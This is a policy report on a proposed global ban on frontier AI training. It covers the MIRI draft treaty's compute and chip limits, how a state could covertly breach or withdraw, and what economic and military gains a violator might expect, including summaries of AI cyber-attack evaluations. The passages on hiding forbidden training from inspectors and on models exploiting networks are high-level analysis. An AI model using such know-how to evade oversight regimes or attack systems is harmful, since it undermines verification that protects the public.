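# National AI development in breach of a global ban, and covert state support for firms

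## What a global AI ban would forbid, and the argument that it would be broken

A global AI ban is a proposed international agreement under which states would stop developing artificial intelligence beyond a stated limit, usually while still using existing systems. No such agreement exists. Most supporters want development to stop short of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all mental tasks, because they think nobody yet knows how to control it. One of the oldest objections, which applies whether or not they are right about the danger, is that some government would continue in secret, probably through its own companies, and end up richer and better armed than the countries that complied.

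### Training, inference and chips

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a computer runs the model on examples or tasks, measures how far the output is from what the developers wanted, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers usually start with one long run on a broad body of data (pre-training) and then improve the result with shorter runs (post-training). Inference is running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question, and it doesn't change the parameters. A ban on development is therefore mostly a ban on training, and a country could comply while still running all its existing chatbots.

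Both activities need compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single step of arithmetic. The scale of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. Engineers describe a chip's speed in FLOP per second, which is a different quantity. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^24 FLOP is a 1 followed by 24 zeros, and it is a hundred times as much as 10^22.

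Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, say that they would rather limit abilities directly, but nobody can predict with confidence what a new model will be able to do before it is trained. They propose limiting compute instead because officials can estimate it beforehand, and larger runs have on the whole produced more capable models. However, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, as researchers find better methods. If that continued for three years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what once took 27 times as much compute, so their proposal also restricts research into training methods.

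Controls on AI development usually focus on chips because inspectors can count them, whereas code and data travel as files. Frontier models need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which very few companies can make. The American firm Nvidia designs the great majority of them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced processors used in them, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Scher and colleagues note, however, that China has an emerging supply chain of its own.

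### The most detailed proposal

Their paper comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. The paper contains a full draft agreement, with commentary and precedents from arms control. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition of as many states as possible, and the halt could last for decades.

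By the paper's estimates, a ban covering only some countries would not hold back AI development for long. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The draft sorts training runs by size:

| Training run | Status under the MIRI draft |
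|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free, with no report or approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed after a report and approval, under monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP, including any further training of a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

The upper limit is strict by industry standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art when the draft was written, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times what the draft would allow. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. States and companies could keep running all of these, and stopping them would hardly be possible anyway, since developers have published the parameters of many. The separate limit on post-training is meant to prevent anyone from substantially improving these existing models.

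In the middle band, a developer would have to hand over the training code, give officials supervised access to the data, and estimate the total compute before starting. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only techniques from an approved list, and the coalition's technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

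These rules would mean little without control of the hardware, so the draft also regulates chips. Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a declared site open to inspectors. States would have 120 days to find and register all such groups. The number 16 follows from the training limits. According to the paper's calculation, 16 H100s running at half their maximum rate, in a low-precision form of arithmetic that suits training, need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. An undeclared cluster just under the limit could therefore complete a small training run in about a week, but a forbidden one would be very slow. On the same assumptions, 10,000 H100s would pass the upper limit of 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day.

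A fairly broad range of activities would remain legal. Companies could sell access to existing models and develop AI for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars. The technical body could grant exceptions to the compute limits for work it considers safe. Factories could keep making AI chips as long as inspectors tracked each chip from fabrication to installation. Inspectors might restrict the connections between chips at a declared site to ensure that it was doing inference, because training with the methods of 2025 needs far more data to pass between chips than inference does.

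The draft permits running existing models because, as judged in August 2025, they did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. Scher and colleagues admit that the draft would need more invasive controls if that stopped being true. Running an AI that could automate much of AI research would help its owner develop a forbidden system, so inspectors would have to find out what the chips were computing as well as whether they were training anything. This part of the design becomes less reliable the longer states wait to sign.

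*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the same numerical limits but has a different governing body. Its council of fifteen states could order an inspection of a suspicious site by majority vote. In the MIRI paper, the council starts with only the United States and China, and both must consent to such an inspection. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, although each country's intelligence agencies would continue to monitor the other.

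### Where diplomacy stands

Governments are far from signing a ban like this. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will did not exist, and the diplomacy of late 2026 supports their assessment, though the subject has become a higher priority.

The main development is a dialogue between the United States and China. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that it would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' descriptions side by side. In almost the same words, both governments said the purpose was to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with a separate channel for communicating about incidents. The White House text uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while the Chinese text uses "AI".

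According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, and that he wanted the talks to prevent misunderstandings as the two countries continued to compete. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Their dispute over American restrictions on advanced chips remained unresolved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

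None of this limits training. The MIRI paper sketches a five-stage path in which secure communication channels between the two governments come in the second stage and negotiations over a ban on large training runs begin only in the third. It is also unclear whether Washington wants to go further. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders there that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). The accord that leading American AI companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary.

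Calls for a real prohibition come from outside the executive branch. In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and allies unveiled a bill on 23 September that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). He was still asking the Senate to act on 2 December (Mint, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares AI A National Emergency On U.S. Senate Floor*). Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, made the case for prohibition to governments generally. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for less at a summit in Barbados, where he called on states to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks and said the aim was "not to stop innovation" (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*).

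The question of who would break a ban is therefore hypothetical for now, but it matters because a government that expects cheating has a reason not to start negotiating.

### Three ways to break an agreement

A state that joined a ban and later wanted to evade it would have three options. They look quite different to outside observers, and a measure that works against one may have no effect on another.

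Open withdrawal means leaving the agreement publicly and resuming development. North Korea did this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. Better detection would not help, because nothing is hidden. To deter this, the MIRI draft would require a departing state to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, send its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment abroad or disable them permanently. If the state still worked towards superintelligence, the others could respond with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions against North Korea did not stop its weapons programme.

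A covert breach means staying in the agreement while secretly doing what it forbids. A government might open all its declared data centres to inspectors while a friendly company trained a prohibited model at an undeclared site. In a nuclear parallel, the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded a special inspection in North Korea after other states shared intelligence about plutonium production that the country had not declared. Covert breaches are the main concern behind the objection to a ban, and most of the mechanisms in the draft exist to detect them.

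Hedging means building up permitted capacity that would allow a fast breach later. For example, a country could join, build a large chip industry under full inspection, and leave once the factories were running. Even perfect inspections would find no violation before it left. The draft has two provisions for this. The whole governing council would have to agree to transfers of chip-making equipment, and would consider how likely the recipient was to withdraw. The council could also cap the number of AI chips produced worldwide each year.

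Hedging matters because it shortens breakout time, the period between the start of a breach and an advantage that others can no longer undo. If states destroyed their AI chips and closed the factories, Scher and colleagues think a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them, giving the others plenty of time to notice and intervene. Their proposal keeps the chips because existing AI is useful and they expect monitoring to work. Every member would therefore hold, in its own territory, much of the equipment needed for a breach.

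### The argument that someone would cheat

The objection that a global AI ban would be broken dates back to at least 2010, when the law professor John McGinnis doubted that states could verify a prohibition on AI. In 2012, the economist James Miller put more weight on military rivalry, which would make each great power afraid to slow down in case the other did not. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), an early survey of the field, describes the incentive both had in mind, which is that AI with general, human-level ability might give overwhelming military, economic or political power to whoever controls it. A stronger version of the objection holds that limits could make matters worse. If the leading country stops, the country in second place has a much better chance of winning the race, and the limits may spur other countries to go faster.

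These early arguments date from a time when AI research did not seem to need much infrastructure. One could imagine a small team succeeding with a good idea and ordinary computers, and it is hard to see what an inspector would have looked for. Sotala and Yampolskiy still included, among the possible causes of a sudden jump, a conceptual breakthrough that would let general AI run on far less hardware. With large-scale training, a forbidden project would now need many chips, a building to hold them and a large supply of electricity. The objection therefore depends on a state being able to hide those things, whereas in 2010 it depended only on a state being able to hide some researchers.

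Scher and colleagues warn that if the compute needed for a given ability kept falling threefold every year, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough for dangerous training. They also think an approach to AI quite unlike today's might need far less hardware from the start, and their draft would not be robust against it.

In its present form the objection comes down to four premises:

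1. **A violator gains a great deal.** A country that goes on developing AI while the others stand still acquires wealth, military power or both, on a scale that justifies the risk of being caught. It is enough for its government to believe this when it decides.
2. **It can hide.** A state with control of its own territory, police and records can keep a large training project out of sight for long enough to profit from it. Military sites are an obvious place, and Scher and colleagues accept that clandestine efforts there may be difficult for foreign intelligence to detect.
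3. **Working through companies makes hiding easier.** Private firms already own most data centres and employ most of the people who know how to train large models. A government that helps them with money, electricity, land or chips looks much like a government with an ordinary industrial policy, and if inspectors do find a forbidden project, it can blame the firm.
4. **Rivals who know this will not keep the ban.** Each government can work through the same reasoning about the others. A state that expects to be cheated has cause to cheat first, to leave, or to refuse to sign.

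The first premise gives states a motive to cheat, and the next two give them an opportunity. The fourth links one state's cheating to the collapse of the whole agreement. The agreement can also collapse if nobody is cheating, as long as governments suspect one another and cannot settle the matter. Scher and colleagues, who favour a ban, expect that if states merely volunteered their chips for monitoring, China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding some. They also expect that leaders would have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project succeeding while the agreement is in force against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building what it was meant to prevent.

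## What a country could gain economically by continuing AI development alone

Under the main proposals, countries that complied with a ban would keep every AI system that existed when it began, and their companies would go on learning to use those systems. The economic gain from breaking the ban would therefore be smaller than if those countries had no AI, and harder to estimate.

### Frozen AI as the baseline

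The draft by Scher and colleagues and the similar ban in Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) would both leave existing systems in use. A violator's gain is therefore how much more its economy produces with newer AI than it would have produced with the existing systems that everyone has.

Suppose that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to growth without restrictions, and that existing systems alone would add one point as firms learned to use them. A country that cheated would gain the other half point a year, which would make its output about 5 percent higher after ten years. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the split. The split would probably also change over time. In the first years, most of the benefit would come from existing systems that firms had barely begun to use, and the cheating country's advantage would grow as those systems ran out of new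 applications.

Complying countries might even get more out of existing AI than they do now, because companies could use the chips and staff they now devote to research to spread AI through the economy. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, made this point in a 2026 report about a milder policy, slowing automated AI research. Companies devote large amounts of these resources to research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments, and only 10 percent into the final training of models.

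How far the violator pulls ahead also depends on how long the ban lasts and how fast a secret project can improve. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that most proposals foresee an end to the restrictions, partly because a broad limit gives up the benefits of further development. A limit that rose when certain conditions were met would also raise the baseline against which the violator's lead is measured. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Over two years, that becomes a factor of between 9 and 3,600, so even specialists can't say how different the violator's AI would be from everyone else's.

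### How newer AI would raise output

The country could gain most directly from cheaper production. If newer AI can do a task that the frozen systems do badly, a firm needs fewer hours of work for the same output, and its costs and prices fall. Each such improvement raises output only once, so to keep growing faster than its rivals, the country would have to keep finding new tasks to give to AI.

Faster research and development could have a more lasting effect. An AI that helped chemists find better battery materials would speed up the next discovery as well as the current one. But people would still have to test the material and build a factory, and better software shortens those stages much less.

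The third route is AI that speeds up AI research, and it is where the largest claims come from. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers and training compute. In their model this happens if the product of three quantities is greater than one:

- The return on research, meaning the growth of efficiency in AI methods divided by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so this is about 1.
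- The response of ability to more efficient methods. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, this is about 6.5.
- The response of research effort to a more able model, which nobody has measured well.

Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, the third quantity must exceed roughly 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI researchers more than about 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, and the company's engineers have reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising, so they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon. IFP notes that, as of August 2026,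 Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration.

A covert project would be worse placed than an ordinary company to start such a process. In a fuller version of the model, better AI brings in money to buy chips, which are then used to produce better AI. A project that can't sell anything has to rely on a government budget and whatever chips it can hide. Some evidence also suggests that improvements in method help mainly at larger scales of training. In the extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues consider, better methods stop helping once training compute stops growing.

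They also warn that an acceleration could be narrow. AI might become much better at improving algorithms, and at other work with easily checked answers, but not much better at the messier work that makes up most of an economy. A violator could then be far ahead in AI research while its national output hardly changed.

### The case for runaway growth

Some researchers expect much more. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defined explosive growth as gross world product growing more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the usual rate. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Davidson, 2025) applied the idea to a single country.

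He imagines AI that can do all cognitive work and, with robots, all physical work. At present a country can't quickly turn its output into more workers. With such AI it could, because more output would pay for more AI and robots, and these would produce more output. The growth rate would then rise as the economy got larger. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose one country starts at 2 percent a year and a country half its size at 1 percent. After forty years the larger economy is five times its original size and the smaller one only 1.7 times, and the ratio between them has gone from 2 to 6. With ordinary growth at equal rates it would have stayed at 2. Ten years later the formula makes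 the larger economy infinite, so it can only describe a phase before physical limits set in.

Davidson raises several objections to his own argument, and they leave it with demanding conditions:

- **More than half of world output.** The United States produces about a quarter. The other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson thinks that a leader in AI might still pass the halfway mark, because a rise like Britain's during the industrial revolution would take the United States to about 70 percent.
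- **Willingness to lose income at first.** No country makes everything it needs, so a leader that cut itself off would have to rebuild foreign supply chains. In one of his examples, output everywhere temporarily falls to a third.
- **Control over copying.** The government would have to stop its own companies from making many profitable sales abroad, since buyers can train their models on the outputs of an AI and take apart the machines it designs.
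- **Strong internal coordination.** Companies would resist such controls. Davidson thinks a determined effort is most likely from a group of allied countries that want to outgrow authoritarian states, or from a small group that has seized power.

He describes his conclusions as lightly held and says that most economists don't expect AI of this kind to speed up growth very much.

These conditions fit an open withdrawal better than a covert breach. A country can't restrict its exports and replace its foreign suppliers without other governments asking why. Its growth would also be visible. Davidson estimates that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AI matched human abilities. If output grew at the same pace, a country that produced a fifth of the world's output would equal all the others combined in about two years, assuming their output didn't grow. Satellites would show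 the new factories and power stations long before then.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks Davidson worries too much about copying. The commenter argues that once AIs do the research, hardly any humans will know the secrets, so human spies will have nobody to recruit. In the commenter's view, even a small country could then outgrow the rest if it had a head start of years, or perhaps only months. The commenter assumes that nobody attacks the country or imposes a very strong trade embargo, but the MIRI draft allows for both force and sanctions.

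### What smaller advantages add up to

A country could profit from breaking the ban even without runaway growth. Suppose the violator and a complying country would have grown at the same rate if AI had stayed frozen, and newer AI multiplies the violator's output by an extra factor m each year. After n years, the violator's lead, as a share of what it would otherwise have produced, is mⁿ − 1.

| Extra factor each year | Lead after 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
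|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| 1.03 | 9% | 16% | 34% |
| 1.10 | 33% | 61% | 159% |

If inspectors exposed the breach in the third year, a violator with the 1.01 advantage would have gained about as much as an ordinary economy gains in one or two good years. Starting size also matters, since an economy 60 percent as large as its rival's would need about 51 years to catch up at 1.01, 17 years at 1.03, and a little over five at 1.10.

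Past experience supports only the first of these factors. *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Syverson 2026) reports that American output per hour worked grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022. If the faster growth continued for a decade, income per person would be 7 percent higher than at the 2010s rate. But growth picked up while investment in AI was still small, around the time of a pandemic surge in new businesses and job changes, so AI can hardly have been the only cause. Syverson also found that sectors of the economy that adopted AI more improved more, but the relationship is weak enough to be due to chance.

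Earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, are a useful comparison because they also spread into nearly every industry. According to Syverson, they added 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade or two. Nobody has observed an addition of 5 to 10 points across a whole economy.

Evidence from individual firms is mixed. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of executives at American companies, found that AI use was widespread but shallow. The executives expected AI to raise labour productivity by 3 percent on average in 2026, according to the survey's *AI Survey Appendix*. The researchers also calculated the expected gain from the changes in revenue and employment that executives attributed to AI, a method that RIETI, a Japanese research institute, describes in a column on the survey. Calculated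 this way, the expected gain was 1.8 percent on average and zero for the median firm.

Executives in several countries are also cautious about the next few years. In a survey of more than 5,000 of them, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent in total over the next three years, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, although those in the United States expected 2.3 percent.

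Some findings are more favourable. ITIF, an American think tank, summarises a study by Tania Babina and colleagues of firms between 2018 and 2024. Firms whose share of AI workers grew one standard deviation faster had productivity growth 7.5 percentage points higher over the six years, or roughly one point a year. This is an association, and may arise because successful firms hire more AI specialists. Firms may also have taken some of the gain from competitors, in which case the country as a whole gained less. Imas wrote in March 2026, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, that revised national figures were beginning to show an effect of AI.

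An extra factor of 1.01 is therefore a reasonable guess at what AI as a whole might add in a rich country, and a rather generous guess at what newer AI would add over frozen AI. A factor of 1.03 would mean at least twice the boost from earlier general-purpose technologies, and 1.10 would need something like Davidson's feedback between output and labour. This evidence cannot rule out the higher figures, because a violator would be using AI that nobody has built yet, but a government that broke a ban expecting them would be relying on theory.

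### Slow adoption and leaking knowledge

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that the country with the best AI will benefit most. In China Leadership Monitor, he argues from past industrial revolutions that great powers gain more from spreading a general-purpose technology through their economies than from introducing it first. He told Wang, in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that this spread depends heavily on institutions that widen education and training. *China vs. USA* (2026), a repost of a newspaper interview with Ding, describes a "diffusion marathon" in which AI, like earlier technologies, could take decades to become part of an economy.

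Syverson explains why the benefits of a new technology arrive late. Firms have to train staff and redesign their work around it, and ordinary accounting treats this as a cost when it is really an investment. Measured productivity therefore looks too low at first and too high later, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. With some earlier technologies, the first phase may have lasted well over a decade. A country that complied with the ban might still be gaining from the AI that existed when the ban began, even at the point when a violator hoped to be pulling ahead. The violator would also have to pay for a similar reorganisation, and would find it hard to retrain workers to use a system whose existence it was denying.

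The best reply is that sufficiently advanced AI could organise its own adoption. Davidson imagines superintelligent systems telling ordinary workers in existing factories how to build better machines. If that happened, Ding's historical cases would be a poor guide to the speed of the change. Thousands of workers would also be in contact with the forbidden AI.

Knowledge also leaks to competitors. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model that improved its answers by reasoning at length before it replied. OpenAI revealed little about its methods when it released o1 in September 2024, but the release showed that the approach worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1. Competitors can also train a model on another model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies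 of distilling its models through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

A project that published nothing and sold nothing would close both these channels. A rival could still erase most of the lead at once by stealing the model. Barnett notes that the parameters of the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, and that a model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. The rival could use the stolen model almost immediately, though it would then be in breach of the ban too. It could also use the theft to expose the project.

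Secrecy thus protects the violator's lead but keeps its economy from using the new AI widely. How much this conflict matters depends on what the violator wants to use the AI for.

### Three ways to profit from a secret system

Selling the AI to the public is the most lucrative use and the easiest to detect. Customers and researchers constantly compare models, and their tests can detect small differences. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 is only one point above its predecessor on Epoch's index. Under a ban, a product much more capable than the frozen systems would prompt an immediate investigation. Foreign buyers could also train their own models on its answers. A slight improvement might be mistaken for better software around an old model, which a ban might allow, but customers wouldn't pay much more for it.

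Better chip designs are harder to trace to a secret AI. A company could use the AI to design a chip and credit its human engineers. Foreign buyers could take the chip apart and learn how it works, but not who or what designed it. Human engineers improve chips every year, so one good design would prove little. Inspectors would have stronger evidence if a company repeatedly beat the industry's usual rate of progress with no matching growth in staff, or if its engineers couldn't explain how they reached their results.

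Using AI to design chips could bring economic gains, since chip design has many of the easily checked problems on which Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to advance first. The gains would come slowly, however, because factories still have to make the new chips, and under the MIRI draft inspectors would track AI chips from the factory onward. Competitors could also copy a new design, whereas an advantage in manufacturing would be easier to keep. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in lithography and stealth aircraft have lasted for decades because they depend on industrial capacity and know-how that nobody can copy from a document.

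A country could hide its AI best by using it to trade in financial markets. Other traders see only orders and prices, and investment funds already keep their methods secret. Regulators might notice unusual profits, but skill, luck or inside information could also explain them. However, the gains would be small for a whole country. Large orders move prices against the trader, and much of what one trader gains another loses, so the trading would not increase what the country's factories and offices produce. If a fund with $10 billion earned an extra 20 percent a year, it would gain $2 billion, or 0.01 percent of the annual output of a $20 trillion economy.

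The same $2 billion from trading would add almost nothing to national income, but it would matter a great deal to the secret project. At the 2025 price, it would buy about 64,000 H100 chips, if the buyer could get them past the inspectors.

A violator could also finish the system in secret, leave the agreement, and then sell the AI openly. Sales would start late and competitors would begin copying at once, but the violator would no longer have to choose between secrecy and income. Its lead would depend on how quickly other countries could restart their own development. Until the announcement, it would bear the project's cost and risk with little economic benefit. This would matter less if it wanted the AI mainly for weapons, since their usefulness to it wouldn't depend on sales.

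## What a country could gain militarily, and what it would risk

A government that wanted forbidden AI for its armed forces could hide it for longer than a company that had to sell it. The military gain, like the economic one, depends on how much the newer AI adds over the frozen systems its rivals still have.

### Three degrees of advantage

People who warn of a military advantage may mean slightly better drones or the power to dominate the world, and the two claims need very different evidence.

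A useful edge makes existing forces somewhat better at what they already do. Showing that newer AI beats older AI at a military task under realistic conditions is enough to establish one. The political scientist James Fearon gives two examples involving ordinary drones, which helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold back Russian advances. The examples appear in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the RAND Corporation.

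If a country has a large but temporary lead, a rival would probably lose a war fought now, but not one fought after the rival had copied the technology or found a counter. Evidence of such a lead has to cover timing as well as strength. For example, if the leader needs three years to turn its AI into weapons and trained units, and the rival needs two years to catch up, the lead will end before the leader can use it.

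An advantage that ends resistance would let the leading country impose its demands on any rival, even one that threatened nuclear retaliation. Anyone claiming that such an advantage is possible would have to show that the country could prevent nearly all of that retaliation, and could be confident enough of this beforehand to risk its own cities.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) similarly distinguishes "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". Subnuclear dominance is the power to subdue adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A strategic monopoly would also overturn the nuclear balance.

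### What the cyber tests measured

Cyberattack is the military use of AI with the best public measurements. It suits a secret project because developing a new way to break into a computer doesn't require a factory.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) covers a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. In one kind of test, the model had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete the expert-level versions of this test before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 percent of the time.

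A harder test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and results were still improving at that limit.

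A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. That simulation focuses on industrial control systems, and no model had solved it before.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimates how long a human expert would need for the cyber tasks that leading models complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this task length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then outperformed both trends. The estimates are rough because only six of the test tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solve nearly all of those.

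If a violator kept up one of these trends for two years while everyone else made no progress, its models could handle tasks 8 times as long as other models could with a doubling every 8 months, or about 34 times as long with a doubling every 4.7 months. A secret project with fewer chips than today's leading companies would probably progress more slowly.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) classed GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" cyber ability. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra built an attack on a hardened browser that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating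 system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

OpenAI was judging its own product, but an outside evaluator also found a large improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests on current commercial software and hardware with no deliberately planted flaws. Astra succeeded on 63 percent of the easy tasks and 30 percent of the medium tasks, compared with 14 percent and 15 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

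If a ban had begun that autumn, Mythos Preview and Astra would both have been among the frozen systems. Defenders could have used them to find and repair flaws in their own networks, and a violator would have needed an AI that could find flaws Astra had missed. But both models are American, and countries without access to them would have been less well protected.

### From a simulated network to a war

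AISI's simulations start with the attacker already inside a network that nobody is defending, and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face.

War is more demanding than either. A criminal who attacks ten companies can profit if three of the attacks succeed, but a commander may need one particular air-defence network to fail at a set hour, and a 3 in 10 chance of that is a poor basis for an invasion. The simulation also ends when the attacker takes over, whereas a real opponent would disconnect machines and restore its data from backups. Fearon expects an attack on a country's military command and communications to disable them only temporarily, so the attacker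 would have to follow it with physical strikes or overthrow the government.

Fearon also points out that cyberattacks make complicated operations less predictable for everyone, because the owner of a failed system can't be sure whether an enemy or an ordinary fault is to blame. When both sides are equally exposed, this uncertainty might make them slightly less willing to start a war. But if one side's AI could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling the enemy's, he thinks its ordinary military operations could become much stronger, at least for a while, though he doesn't know whether this is realistic. This possibility is probably the best military argument for breaking a ban, because such an imbalance would arise from one-sided development.

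Most other military uses would take longer. An AI might design an excellent drone swarm in an afternoon, but people would still have to build the factories, make the drones and train soldiers to use them. Fearon suspects the largest military gains will go to whichever country uses AI to make its arms industry far more efficient. An effort on that scale would be hard to hide. He also guesses that AI will favour defenders on land, since attackers have to cross open ground and better surveillance makes them easier to hit. But he accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

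A country that secretly broke the ban could see its lead grow until it was discovered, because competitors catch up by training new models and countries that complied with the ban would have stopped doing so. This makes it hard to judge from present experience how long a lead would last. AISI found that models anyone can download trailed the best ones in cyber ability by 6 to 10 months in 2025, and that the gap had since narrowed, but those models were developed without a ban.

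### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues list several inventions that might bring a strategic monopoly. New sensors could make the ocean "transparent" and reveal nuclear submarines. AI might locate every mobile missile launcher, or run a missile defence good enough to prevent retaliation. They also argue more broadly that superintelligence would speed up all later weapons research, and that its sole owner might overwhelm other countries as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs.

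These are possibilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't say how reliable each invention would have to be. Fearon's paper is mainly about that question. He intends his argument to cover everything from today's models to superintelligence, and it runs as follows:

1. Nuclear weapons allow a country to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. A rival that became much richer through AI would still face the same threat.
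2. To remove that threat, an attacker must either destroy the weapons before their owner can launch them or stop them on the way.
3. A disarming strike would have to deal with submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at nearly the same time. It would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it in full. The defender could make it harder still by adding decoys.
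4. A cyberattack could try to disable the weapons or the systems that control them. The defender can keep those systems off outside networks and protect the remaining links with strong encryption. Any damage would also probably be temporary.
5. A missile defence would have to cope with decoys and with missiles that change course unpredictably. Even a perfect one would not be enough, because a country can also deliver a nuclear weapon by sea or smuggle it in.
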